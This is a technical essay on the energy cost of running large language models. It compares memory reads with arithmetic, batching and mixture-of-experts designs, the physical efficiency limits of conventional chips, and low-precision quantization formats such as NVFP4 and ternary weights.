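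Specified efficiency falls surprisingly little when the measurement covers the whole data centre instead of the chip alone. NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt data centre lists 40,000 Rubin chips performing 7 × 10^20 dense 8-bit operations per second, or 7 trillion per joule for the whole site. The site's 2.5 kilowatts per chip also has to power the general-purpose processors and the network. These are planned figures, and the speed is a theoretical peak, so they are a poor guide to what the site would achieve on a real workload.

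### From operations to tokens

Joules per token depend heavily on what the user asks for. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. Epoch corrected the theoretical speeds by fitting its model of chip speed to 111 benchmark runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5. In the best fit, the chips reached 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory speed, with an extra delay of 5 milliseconds at each step.

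For requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the fitted model gives 400,000 output tokens per second from a rack of 72 chips. At about 1,000 watts per chip, that is 0.18 joules per output token, including the energy to read eight input tokens but excluding cooling and the rest of the rack. With 128,000 input tokens, the estimated total output of the world's Blackwell chips falls from 20 billion tokens per second to 500 million. Each output token then takes about forty times as much energy, or some 7 joules, although the hardware's peak operations per joule haven't changed.

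Tkachenko's figure of 4 joules per token for Llama 65B works out to about 3 × 10^10 operations per joule, a fortieth of the H100's 16-bit peak. Older chips may account for some of the shortfall.

Peak figures can understate progress too. NVIDIA projects that Rubin will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell on a version of Kimi K2, although its peak 8-bit efficiency is less than twice Blackwell's. The projection is for a favourable case, but independent data show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI now publishes an index for inference hardware that counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic.

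### One token for one user

Mistral Large 4 is a useful test case for a personal device. Its French developer, Mistral, lists it as open-weight, so people can run it on their own machines. It is a mixture-of-experts network, which divides most of its weights into groups called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Gerke reports in *Mistral stellt sein bislang größtes KI-Modell vor* that it has a trillion weights, of which about 49 billion are active for any one token.

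Suppose that one person runs it at 4 bits, on hardware that reads memory at 5 picojoules per bit.

1. The full set of weights takes up 500 gigabytes. The device has to store all of it, because the next token may need any of the experts.
2. The active weights for one token take up 49 × 10^9 × 4 = 1.96 × 10^11 bits. Reading them costs 0.98 joules.
3. At two operations per active weight, the arithmetic takes 9.8 × 10^10 operations. At Blackwell's peak of 9 trillion per joule they cost 0.011 joules, and at Rubin's about 0.006.

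Reading the weights takes about ninety times as much energy as the arithmetic on a Blackwell chip, and more than 150 times as much on Rubin. At ten tokens per second, the reading takes 10 watts and the arithmetic about 0.1 watts. Even if the arithmetic took no energy, the total would fall by only about 1 percent.

The calculation leaves out attention, the part of a language model that compares each new token with the text before it. To avoid recomputing that text at every step, the machine stores a summary of each earlier token in the KV cache and reads these summaries back for each new token. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 imply a cache of about 33 kilobytes per earlier token. With 8,500 earlier tokens, reading the cache adds 0.01 joules per new token. Mistral lists a limit of a million tokens for Large 4. If its cache is as compact as Kimi's, reading it at that limit would add 1.3 joules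 per new token, more than reading the weights takes.

Attention also takes more arithmetic. In Epoch AI's account of Kimi K2.6, the arithmetic for one output token, which is compared with 8,500 earlier tokens, takes a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at most half a microsecond. At 72 kilowatts, that is less than 0.04 joules. In conversations of ordinary length, then, the weights still account for most of the energy.

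A data-centre chip serving a single user would also waste energy because its arithmetic units would be idle nearly all the time. Two Rubin chips have enough memory to hold the model. For each token, reading the active weights at the full combined speed of the two chips' memory would take 0.64 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take 1.4 microseconds, or about 0.2 percent as long. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the same percentage in an example with a 1.6-terabyte model spread over twenty H100s. If the two Rubin chips drew their rated power throughout, each token would take 2.3 to 2.9 joules. Idle circuits draw less power than busy ones, so the true figure probably lies below that range but above 1 joule.

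### Batching

Companies that serve many users save most of this energy by batching, which means processing one token for each of many users in the same step. The chip reads each block of weights once and multiplies it by every user's data. The users share the energy of that read, but each still needs separate arithmetic and a separate KV cache.

Hundreds of users in a batch together need almost every expert, so the machine has to read all 500 gigabytes at each step. At 5 picojoules per bit, this takes 20 joules. For Kimi K2.6 on a 72-chip rack, with 8,000-token inputs, Epoch AI calculates that total output rises with the number of users up to about 870. With 870 users, each user's share of the read is 0.023 joules, compared with 0.98 joules for a person running Mistral Large 4 alone. The energy per user falls about 43-fold rather than 870-fold because a lone user reads only the experts that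 their own token needs.

Beyond 870 users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, so larger batches slow down every user without increasing total output. With 25,000 tokens of input, the limit falls to 130 users, because attention uses up the arithmetic capacity sooner. Each user's share of the read is then 0.15 joules. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* describes the trade-off as a choice of two from fast, big and cheap.

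A personal device has only one user, but it can still process the tokens of a prompt together, because they are all known in advance. Reading every weight from memory once for an 8,000-token prompt takes 20 joules, or 0.0025 joules per token, which is less than the arithmetic takes. When the model generates text, each new token depends on the one before, so the device has to read the weights from memory again for each one.

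Speculative decoding avoids part of this. A small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match its own output. Epoch AI finds that this roughly triples writing speed for a fixed batch when memory is the bottleneck. On a personal device, it would save a lot of energy with a dense network, which uses every weight for every token, because one read of the weights could yield about three tokens. It would probably save much less with a mixture-of-experts network, because each guessed token may need different experts, and the device has to read those even for guesses it rejects.

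The owner could also run several tasks at once, such as twenty agents working on different parts of a problem. If each token's 49 billion active weights were a random selection, twenty tokens would together need about 63 percent of the network. Reading those weights would take 12.7 joules, or 0.63 per token, only about a third less than reading them separately for each token. Getting close to a data centre's 0.023 joules would take hundreds of agents, each with its own KV cache of a few hundred megabytes.

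For a single user, the mixture-of-experts design saves more energy than any of these methods. A dense network with a trillion weights would have to read all 500 gigabytes for every token it generated. This would use 20 joules per token, or 200 watts at ten tokens per second.

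## How much better conventional chips could get

Faster memory and larger batches can bring a chip closer to its peak efficiency, but the peak has a limit of its own. The ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated, 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4 bits, works out to 2.1 × 10^-16 joules per operation. They added up the two largest costs of arithmetic, which are switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

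energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

The wire term has no factor of ½ because it covers both charging and draining a wire. The formula leaves out leakage. With the least leaky transistors they consider possible, a chip with as many transistors as the H100 would leak around a hundred-thousandth of a watt, far less than it would use for switching. They warn that this holds only if the voltage is not too low.

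### Transistors

Earlier studies estimated that a conventional transistor needs at least 3 × 10^-20 to 6 × 10^-19 joules to switch reliably. Ho and colleagues extended the upper end to 10^-18, so their range is about 10 to 350 times the Landauer bound. An H100 uses an average of 4.8 × 10^-17 joules per switch, including the energy for its wires, which is almost fifty times the top of that range.

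Their figure of 300 transistors for a 4-bit multiplier comes from a published circuit with 16 AND gates and 12 small adding circuits. That circuit has 368 transistors, and engineers can save some by designing it as a whole. If a tenth of the 300 switch in each operation, that gives 30 switches. Their upper figure of 3,000 switches allows for ten times as many transistors, to cover control logic and other overheads, with all of them switching.

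The count is for a multiplication, and the addition that follows can need more transistors. A running total of 256 products, each 8 bits long, needs 16 bits. Ho and colleagues use 28 transistors per bit for a full adder, so the adding circuit has 448 transistors, which is still well within their range.

### Wires and voltage

Wire capacitance depends on the insulator between the wires. Better insulators could cut this capacitance by a factor of about four at most, but Ho and colleagues allowed for a tenfold cut to keep their upper limit optimistic.

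They estimated wire length from the H100, where each transistor takes up about 10,000 square nanometres, so neighbours are roughly 100 nanometres apart. Calculating from the chip's power instead gave 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, five times the 48-nanometre spacing between transistor gates in the best process of the time. They assumed this ratio would persist, so an industry forecast of 38-nanometre spacing in 2037 gives 190 nanometres of wire. At the extreme, a gate 0.5 nanometres long, about the length of the repeating unit of a silicon crystal, gives 12.5 nanometres of wire.

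Voltage matters more than either because energy use depends on its square. In theory, transistors can still switch at 36 millivolts, but an "on" transistor would then carry only about four times the current of an "off" one, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use more energy than the low voltage saved. In one study, a 16-bit multiplier used the least energy at about 0.2 volts. Below that, it ran so slowly that the extra leakage outweighed the saving. According to another study, practical chips need 0.5 volts. Ho and colleagues settled on a range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

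The usual view, given in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026), is that reliability margins, electrical noise and the demand for speed prevent engineers from cutting the voltage much further. McCourt, Fiete and colleagues dispute part of this in *Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic* (2026). Transistors on a chip differ from one another, and at low voltage these differences make many gates fail. Engineers have assumed that one failed gate ruins the whole circuit.

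In simulations at 80 to 140 millivolts, the failures were milder. A failed gate passed on a slightly weakened signal, and the next healthy gate restored it. The output was wrong only when a cluster of gates failed together. The cluster had to be larger at lower voltages, with roughly eight gates needed at about 84 millivolts. If one gate in a hundred fails, the chance that eight particular gates all fail is (10^-2)^8, or 10^-16. The result held for two kinds of adder and two kinds of multiplier.

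McCourt and colleagues think this could make AI inference 10 to 100 times more efficient, but they haven't built a chip, and their simulations cover only permanent faults from manufacturing. They expect to handle leakage by keeping the circuits busy, and to handle temporary errors with codes designed for matrix arithmetic. Setting the voltage to 0.1 volts in the formula, with every other quantity in the middle of its range, raises the ceiling by a factor of less than two. The gain is modest because Ho and colleagues treat the energy per switch as a separate quantity, so a lower voltage reduces only the wire term.

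### Combining the terms

The middle column gives the geometric mean of each range, which is the midpoint when the range is measured in powers of ten.

| Quantity | Most efficient | Middle | Least efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10^-20 | 1.7 × 10^-19 | 10^-18 |
| Switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance (picofarads per cm) | 0.2 | 0.63 | 2 |
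| Length of each wire (nanometres) | 12.5 | 49 | 190 |
| Voltage (volts) | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.6 |

With the middle values, the transistors and the wires each take a little over 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation, so together they allow 9.3 × 10^15 operations per joule. The published estimate is half of this because Ho and colleagues drew each quantity at random from its range many times and took the geometric mean of the resulting efficiencies. In most draws, one of the two energies is much larger than the other and makes up most of the total, which lowers the average efficiency.

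The results have a standard deviation of 0.7 powers of ten, or a factor of five either way. This gives a range of about 9 × 10^14 to 2.4 × 10^16 operations per joule, which Ho and colleagues summarise as room for a 50- to 1,000-fold improvement. The spread reflects their judgement of how uncertain the inputs are, so different input ranges would change it. The number of switches matters most, since it varies a hundredfold and multiplies both terms. The paper also miscalculates the range for wires alone, giving 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 when its inputs multiply out to 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19.

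### What the ceiling leaves out

Ho and colleagues counted only the wires inside the arithmetic unit, although they acknowledge that real chips also fetch data over longer wires. At the ceiling, a multiply-accumulate would take 4.3 × 10^-16 joules. Reading its 4-bit weight from memory at 5 picojoules per bit would still take 2 × 10^-11 joules, or 47,000 times as much. A device serving a single user would read each weight once per token, which would limit it to about 10^11 operations per joule. Even if 870 users of a dense network shared each read, reading would take about fifty times as much energy as the arithmetic.

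Better memory would help, but probably not enough. Ho and colleagues list 10 femtojoules (10^-14 joules) for storing a bit in DRAM, not counting the long wires. Reading a DRAM cell drains it, so the machine has to store the bit again after each read. Storing the bits again would alone take 4 × 10^-14 joules per weight, which would limit a single-user device to about 1 percent of the ceiling. A chip could instead keep all its weights in the fast memory beside its arithmetic units, but that memory normally uses six transistors per bit, so Mistral Large 4 would need 24 trillion transistors, as many as 300 H100s contain.

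Ho and colleagues define a conventional chip as one that computes digitally, loses its switching energy as heat, represents bits by electric charge, keeps memory separate from logic and uses no engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. This definition excludes analog chips, optical links, circuits that recover their switching energy, and chips that compute inside the memory, so any of these could in principle exceed the ceiling. It includes FinFETs and other transistors with three-dimensional shapes.

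### The room left in 2026

The "two hundred times" figure comes from a comparison with the H100 at 16 bits. Ho and colleagues divided their ceiling by 16, following the square rule for precision, to get 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, which is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12.

Rubin performs 1.7 to 2.2 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, which leaves room to improve by a factor of 130 to 170. It also has a 4-bit mode, which can be compared with the ceiling directly. In that mode it performs 15 to 19 trillion operations per joule, leaving a factor of 250 to 310. The 4-bit factor is larger because Rubin is only about nine times as efficient at 4 bits as at 16, rather than sixteen times as expected from the square rule. For a whole data centre, NVIDIA lists 1.4 × 10^21 4-bit operations per second for training at 100 megawatts, which leaves a factor of about 340.

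These factors overstate how much the arithmetic could improve, because they compare the ceiling for an arithmetic unit with the power of a whole chip and its memory. The 2023 figure for the arithmetic circuit alone was 0.15 picojoules per 16-bit operation, only 44 times the energy per operation at the ceiling. The rest of the factor of 207 comes from everything else on the H100.

Some papers put the minimum energy per operation much higher. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts it at around 100 femtojoules and cites Ho and colleagues, whose central figures are 0.2 femtojoules at 4 bits and 3.4 at 16 bits. Rubin already uses 50 to 70 femtojoules per 4-bit operation, so the minimum at that precision must be below 100. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) assigns the range from 1 to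 100 femtojoules to technologies beyond digital chips. If Ho and colleagues are right, conventional chips could reach most of that range too.

### Why Frank's estimate is lower

In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) argued that conventional chips were only about a factor of ten from their limit. They considered the energy needed to switch a logic node, meaning a gate's output together with the wires and other gates it drives. In the 2022 edition of the industry's roadmap, this energy falls only about twofold by 2037, to roughly 0.2 femtojoules. They thought it might fall by another factor of four or so before the random thermal motion of electrons began to disturb the transistors.

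Ho and colleagues allow about the same energy, 0.2 femtojoules, for a complete 4-bit operation that uses hundreds of switches. The two groups disagree about how much capacitance each switch has to charge. Frank and Edwards multiply the energy of a bare transistor by 30 to 40 to cover the wiring inside and outside the gate, the other gates it drives, and the larger transistors needed to drive them. Ho and colleagues start from the energy of a minimal reliable switch and add one very short wire. At 0.245 volts, about the middle of Ho and colleagues' range, Frank and Edwards get 4 × 10^-17 joules per node. The middle values in the table give 3.6 × 10^-19 joules for a switch and its wire, less than a hundredth as much.

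The disagreement is smaller for whole operations, but still large. Frank and Edwards put the practical limit for 8-bit arithmetic at roughly 29 femtojoules per operation, their estimate of the energy used when one synapse fires in the brain. That allows 3.5 × 10^13 operations per joule. The other ceiling, scaled to 8 bits, is 34 times higher. By Frank and Edwards's figure, chips could become only about four times as efficient as Rubin at 8 bits.

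Their "ten times" leaves out some of what engineers can improve. They compared the top supercomputers of 1997 and 2022 and found that operations per joule rose about 42,000-fold, with devices and system design each contributing a factor of about 200. A chip design that wastes fewer switches can raise efficiency even if transistors stop improving.

Getting from the H100 to the central ceiling would take about a third as many switches per operation, an eightfold energy saving from lower voltage, and an eightfold cut in the capacitance charged at each switch. The cut in switches is plausible, since the H100 has many transistors that do no arithmetic. The cut in capacitance is the hardest to reconcile with the roadmap, on which gate spacing shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037 and wire capacitance per centimetre doesn't fall. If shrinking stopped there, the total improvement would be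 about thirtyfold instead of two hundredfold. Thirtyfold seems a better guide to what ordinary chip-making could deliver, while two hundredfold is closer to what the materials might allow.

### Older reviews and newer roadmaps

Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, put the lowest workable voltage at around 0.2 volts. Lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut switching energy about twelvefold. He also reported that circuits operating near or below the voltage at which transistors normally turn on could use up to 100 times less energy, but would run more slowly.

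Markov also warned against trusting limits too readily. Chipmakers had used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres to make 14-nanometre features, well below the size that simple optical theory suggested was possible. But forecasts had also been too optimistic, and the 10-gigahertz processors that the industry once expected never arrived.

IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* sets requirements for chips 15 years ahead. Tom's Hardware reports that the research centre imec's own roadmap runs to 2038, but that gate spacing stops shrinking around 2030. After that, imec expects increases in density to come from new designs, such as stacking the two types of transistor on top of each other. Stacking fits more transistors into each gram of chip but also concentrates their heat. Frank and Edwards calculated that using the full increase in density on the 2022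 roadmap would raise a 700-watt chip's power to 5,600 watts. Keeping the power constant would mean slowing a 3.18-gigahertz processor to 440 megahertz.

Semiconductor Digest reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's N2 process uses 24 to 35 percent less power than its predecessor, N3E. A 200-fold gain in energy efficiency would take 12 to 19 such steps, or roughly 40 to 60 years at the current pace of about three years per step. If AI chips instead kept improving by 40 percent a year, the trend Epoch AI measured, they would achieve the 250- to 310-fold improvement still possible beyond Rubin in about 17 years. That faster rate depends on continued gains from chip design and lower precision, and there is little room to reduce precision below four bits.

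Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* modelled speed instead of energy and predicted that graphics processors would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second at 32 bits. Rubin is already at the low end of that range, at 1.3 × 10^14 according to Wccftech. The forecast leaves out specialised matrix units, which do most of the computation in AI. Kaarsberg (2024) describes a US Department of Energy programme that aims for a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency over two decades. That target matches the top of Ho and colleagues' range.

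### From the ceiling to the Landauer bound

Scaled to 8-bit operations, the ceiling for conventional chips is 1.2 × 10^15 operations per joule, about 25,000 times lower than the Landauer figure of 3 × 10^19 from Davidson and colleagues. At 4 bits, the gap is about 15,000-fold if each operation erases about five bits.

The middle values in the table show roughly how that 4-bit gap arises:

- **Intermediate steps, about 6 times.** Even a bare multiplier switches about 30 transistors to do work that needs only five erasures.
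- **Control logic and other overheads, about 10 times.** These raise the count from 30 switches to 300.
- **Reliability, about 60 times.** Each switch uses 1.7 × 10^-19 joules, compared with a Landauer bound of 2.9 × 10^-21.
- **Wires, about 2 times.** Charging them takes about as much energy as switching the transistors.

Together these give a factor of about 7,000, and the effect of averaging over uncertain inputs doubles it.

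Engineers can reduce the factor for control logic by building more specialised chips, though these can run fewer kinds of program. Reducing the factor for reliability substantially would probably require circuits that recover their switching energy.

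## Low-precision arithmetic and quantization

Using fewer bits per number raises operations per joule without better transistors, and much of the recent progress in AI chips came from doing so. Quantization rounds a network's numbers to a format with fewer bits. The energy it saves depends on how much of the total goes to arithmetic and how much to memory, and engineers can reduce the bits only until the rounding makes the network too inaccurate.

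### Energy and the number of bits

The size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of its precision in bits. *Pareto-Optimal Quantized ResNet Is Mostly 4-bit* (2021) uses this to justify assuming that the energy of a multiplication also grows with the square, so halving the precision cuts it to a quarter. The energy needed to store, move or add a number is roughly proportional to its number of bits, so halving the precision only halves it.

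The typical values that Ho and colleagues compiled, 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and 5 picojoules for each bit read from memory, give the following for one weight:

| Step | 16 bits (picojoules) | 4 bits (picojoules) | Energy saved (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-accumulate | 0.30 | 0.019 | 0.28 |
| Reading the weight from memory | 80 | 20 | 60 |

Arithmetic energy falls sixteenfold and memory-read energy only fourfold, but the absolute saving is over 200 times larger for the read. A device serving one user reads each weight once per token, so its energy use falls fourfold. If 870 users of a dense network share each read, the total energy per weight and user falls about ninefold, from 0.39 to 0.042 picojoules.

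Real arithmetic circuits save less energy than the square rule predicts. In *FPnew* (2020), an open-source design for an arithmetic unit, each halving of the number format's width cut the energy per number by 58 to 66 percent, compared with 75 percent under the square rule. Half the operations in a multiply-accumulate are additions, and the running total has to stay wide even when the inputs are narrow. For a complete AI accelerator, *VS-Quant* (2021) found that going below 8 bits saved at most half the energy.

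A chip can save more energy than the square rule predicts if it also lowers its voltage when it works at low precision. *A Construction Kit for Efficient Low Power Neural Network Accelerator Designs* (2021), a survey, describes a chip that did this and used over 50 times less energy per multiply-accumulate at 4 bits than at 16. The survey also found that circuits able to switch between precisions use up to 94 percent more energy at full precision than fixed-precision ones, and some designs that process a few bits at a time use up to 14 times as much.

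### One block of weights by hand

An integer format spaces its values evenly. A floating-point format divides its bits between a sign, an exponent that sets the size of the number, and a mantissa that holds its digits, so its values are close together near zero and farther apart at large magnitudes. This suits neural networks, which have many small weights and a few large ones. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for networks, has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits.

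The 4-bit floating-point format on NVIDIA's chips has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, so it can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Real weights rarely fit this range, so groups of neighbouring weights share a scale factor that stretches or shrinks them to fit. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes NVFP4, a version in which each block of sixteen weights has an 8-bit scale. A further 32-bit scale covers the whole matrix, and the example below sets it to 1.

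1. Take sixteen weights: 0.375, −0.210, 0.020, −0.012, 0.095, 0.150, −0.055, 0.008, −0.300, 0.070, 0.033, −0.120, 0.005, −0.028, 0.180, −0.080.
2. The largest magnitude is 0.375 and has to become 6, so the scale is 0.375 ÷ 6 = 0.0625.
3. Divide every weight by the scale: 6, −3.36, 0.32, −0.19, 1.52, 2.4, −0.88, 0.13, −4.8, 1.12, 0.53, −1.92, 0.08, −0.45, 2.88, −1.28.
4. Round each to the nearest value the format allows: 6, −3, 0.5, 0, 1.5, 2, −1, 0, −4, 1, 0.5, −2, 0, −0.5, 3, −1.5.
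5. To use the weights, multiply by the scale again: 0.375, −0.188, 0.031, 0, 0.094, 0.125, −0.063, 0, −0.250, 0.063, 0.031, −0.125, 0, −0.031, 0.188, −0.094.

The block now takes 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits instead of 256, or 4.5 bits per weight. The largest weight is unchanged, the three smallest are rounded to zero, and −0.300 becomes −0.250. For a trillion-weight network such as Mistral Large 4, the scales add an eighth to the earlier estimates, bringing them to 563 gigabytes of storage and 1.1 joules per token to read the weights for a single user.

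One unusually large weight can make the rest of its block much less accurate. If the first weight were 3.75, the scale would be 0.625, and twelve of the other fifteen weights would round to zero because they are smaller than 0.156. Smaller blocks limit how many weights one large value can affect, which is why NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 weights where an older format, MXFP4, uses 32. MXFP4 also restricts its scales to powers of two. A block whose largest weight was 0.38 would need a scale of 0.0633, but the next power of two up is 0.125. At that scale the largest weight would become about 3, and the values 4 and 6 would go unused.

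Another remedy is to mix the numbers before rounding them. A Hadamard transform replaces a group of numbers with sums and differences of all of them, which spreads an outlier across the group. If the chip applies the same transform to both factors of a matrix product, the transforms cancel. The mixing itself takes energy. *LightRot* (2026), a paper on a chip for 4-bit language models, found that a straightforward version of such a rotation raised the energy for one block of layers in an 8-billion-weight model to 31.3 millijoules, twice what ordinary 8-bit arithmetic took. The chip needed a rotation scheme that used less energy to make 4 bits worthwhile.

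### Rounding after training and during it

The simplest method is to train a network at 16 bits and round the finished weights. Better versions choose each rounding to offset earlier rounding errors. *OSFP4* (2026) compares several methods for rounding both the weights and the activations (the numbers passed between layers) of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Averaged over seven tests, simple rounding to NVFP4 kept 96.7 percent of the 16-bit score, and the best method kept 98.9 percent. Gaps of a point or so may be noise, since one method that rounded only the weights scored 100.2 percent.

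In quantization-aware training, the network computes with rounded weights while the training program applies its small adjustments to a high-precision copy. A rounded weight changes once enough adjustments have accumulated. This lets the network learn to compensate for the rounding. The method usually rounds only the weights, so the multiplications still run at high precision. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that it saves no computation during training. It does reduce memory reads when the network is in use.

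Low-precision training also rounds the activations and the gradients, which determine how each weight is adjusted, so that most multiplications run at 4 bits. NVIDIA's method rounds each gradient randomly to one of the two neighboring values, with probabilities set by how close each one is. A scaled gradient of 2.4 becomes 2 with a probability of 60 percent and 3 with a probability of 40 percent, so the average remains 2.4. Always rounding to the nearest value would introduce small errors in a consistent direction, which could add up over trillions of tokens.

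In 2025, NVIDIA trained a network with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text at 4 bits, and again at 8 bits for comparison. The 4-bit network's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, was less than 1 percent higher for most of the run and about 1.5 percent higher at the end. It scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62 percent for the 8-bit network. It did worse on programming, scoring 56.7 percent against 59.5 percent, but NVIDIA suspects this gap is noise in the tests.

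NVIDIA kept 16 percent of the network's linear layers, which do the large matrix multiplications, at 16 bits. These were mostly at the end of the network, and training diverged when all the linear layers used 4 bits. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) confirmed this with an improved recipe in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*. Their 8-billion-weight model diverged after 300 billion tokens when all its layers used 4 bits, but with the last 15 percent at 16 bits it reached a trillion tokens with a loss gap under 1.2 percent. They also found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens and that weaker recipes often looked better early on, so short experiments are poor evidence that a low-precision method works.

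The largest test so far is *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a model with 550 billion weights that NVIDIA trained at 4 bits on 20 trillion tokens. A full 16-bit run would have been very expensive, so the company branched off three short 16-bit runs of 74 billion tokens each. The gap in loss between 4-bit and 16-bit training averaged below 0.4 percent. These branches started from weights already trained at 4 bits, so they can't show the full gain from training at 16 bits from the start. For a smaller related model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that switching to 8 bits late in training improved the loss but not the test scores.

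### Ternary weights

Microsoft's BitNet models go much further. In the original *BitNet* (2023), every weight was +1 or −1, with a scale factor for each matrix. Multiplying by such a weight means keeping a number or flipping its sign, so nearly all the remaining arithmetic is addition. *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) added zero as a third value, so each weight takes log2 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. It kept the activations at 8 bits. The version with 3 billion weights used 3.55 times less memory than a conventional network of the same size. Its weights would fill about 0.6 gigabytes if packed tightly, but the model used 2.22, probably because the memory also has to hold activations and other data.

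Microsoft's *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes a ternary model with 2 billion weights, trained on 4 trillion tokens, and claims that it performs on par with leading full-precision models of similar size. Those models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ternary weights. *Binary Neural Networks for Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, describes a later version, BitNet a4.8, that also compresses the activations. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) lists newer models from other developers, including a reasoning model called Maple. Maple has 20 billion weights, far fewer than the 550 billion in the network NVIDIA trained at 4 bits.

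Reducing the number of multiplications cuts energy by a smaller factor, because the additions remain. *Decode Late, Multiply Once* (2026) gives a formula for the limit. With 2-bit weights there are only four possible weight values, so a chip can add up all the inputs that share a value and multiply each of the four sums once. For 1,024 inputs this takes 4 multiplications instead of 1,024, a 256-fold reduction. The energy of the arithmetic falls only 3-fold if decoding and multiplying together use twice as much energy as an addition, and 8.7-fold if they use eight times as much.

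### Losses that averages hide

Kumar and colleagues trained 465 small language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits and rounded each of them further after training. The damage from rounding grew exponentially as the number of bits fell. It also grew with the number of training tokens per weight, and extra training could eventually make the rounded network worse. They suggest that a heavily trained network stores more information in each weight, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. The models had at most 1.7 billion weights, so the exact numbers may not carry over to large ones. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) cites work by Ouyang and colleagues, who reached a similar conclusion.

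The effect of heavy training on rounding matters for small devices because developers often train small networks for much longer than usual, so that they perform well while staying cheap to run. Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight, while Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained on about 36. If heavier training also makes rounding more harmful at larger sizes, a huge network should tolerate rounding after training better than a small, heavily trained one.

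Rounding can damage particular abilities even when a network's average score barely changes. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of two models on many tests. The median test kept 99.6 percent of its 16-bit score for the larger model and 99.2 percent for the smaller one, but the larger model fell from 76.9 to 73.8 percent on a multilingual knowledge test. In a separate experiment on long documents, 4-bit versions lost 2.7 to 3.6 points on a test of telling similar passages apart, several times the statistical uncertainty, while three other long-document tests showed no clear change. Noise can also raise scores, as when the 4-bit model scored almost six points higher on a test of professional tasks.

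Low-precision storage seems to reduce recall of rare facts most. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a laptop model that stores its experts, which hold most of its 74 billion weights, at about 2 bits per weight. This shrank the model from 148 to 22.1 gigabytes. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 88.8 to 86.4 percent, but its accuracy on a test of obscure knowledge fell from 21.8 to 16.9 percent, a loss of more than a fifth. The experts can be rounded this coarsely only because the attention layers and the table of word representations use 8.5 bits per weight, and the weights that choose the experts use 32.

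Rounding can also make a reasoning model write more. If it halves the energy per token but doubles the number of tokens, it saves no energy. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that aggressively rounded models often reach the correct answer partway through but fail to settle on it. Rounding left mathematical words stable and mostly disturbed words that mark hesitation or a change of approach. Discouraging fifty of these words shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23 percent.

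*STEPQuant* (2026) reports an extreme case in models that carry a running summary of the text, updated at every token. With that summary rounded uniformly to 4 bits, one model solved almost none of the problems from two mathematics competitions and wrote an average of about 64,000 tokens per problem, close to its limit of 65,536. Unlike errors in fixed weights, errors in the summary can accumulate. A less uniform 4-bit rounding scheme largely preserved the accuracy.

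### Fewer bits, more weights

A device with fixed memory could hold twice as many weights if each took half the bits. Kumar and colleagues express the trade-off as an effective number of weights. A network with N weights of P bits each, trained with the rounding in the loop, performs like a high-precision network with

N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

weights, where γ is a constant fitted to the data. If the memory holds M bits, N is M/P, and the effective number is M × (1 − e^(−P/γ))/P. This rises as P falls, so under the formula a device short of memory should always prefer more weights with fewer bits, although the gain shrinks at each step. The experiments went down only to 3 bits, so the formula is a guess at 1 or 2. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a similar formula for models with very few bits.

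The result changes if the activations and the stored summaries of earlier tokens are also kept at lower precision. Each contributes a factor of the same form, and at low precision each factor shrinks in proportion to P. The effective number of weights then falls as the cube of P, while the energy per multiplication falls at best as the square. Some intermediate precision is therefore optimal, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that training below 4 bits may be a mistake.

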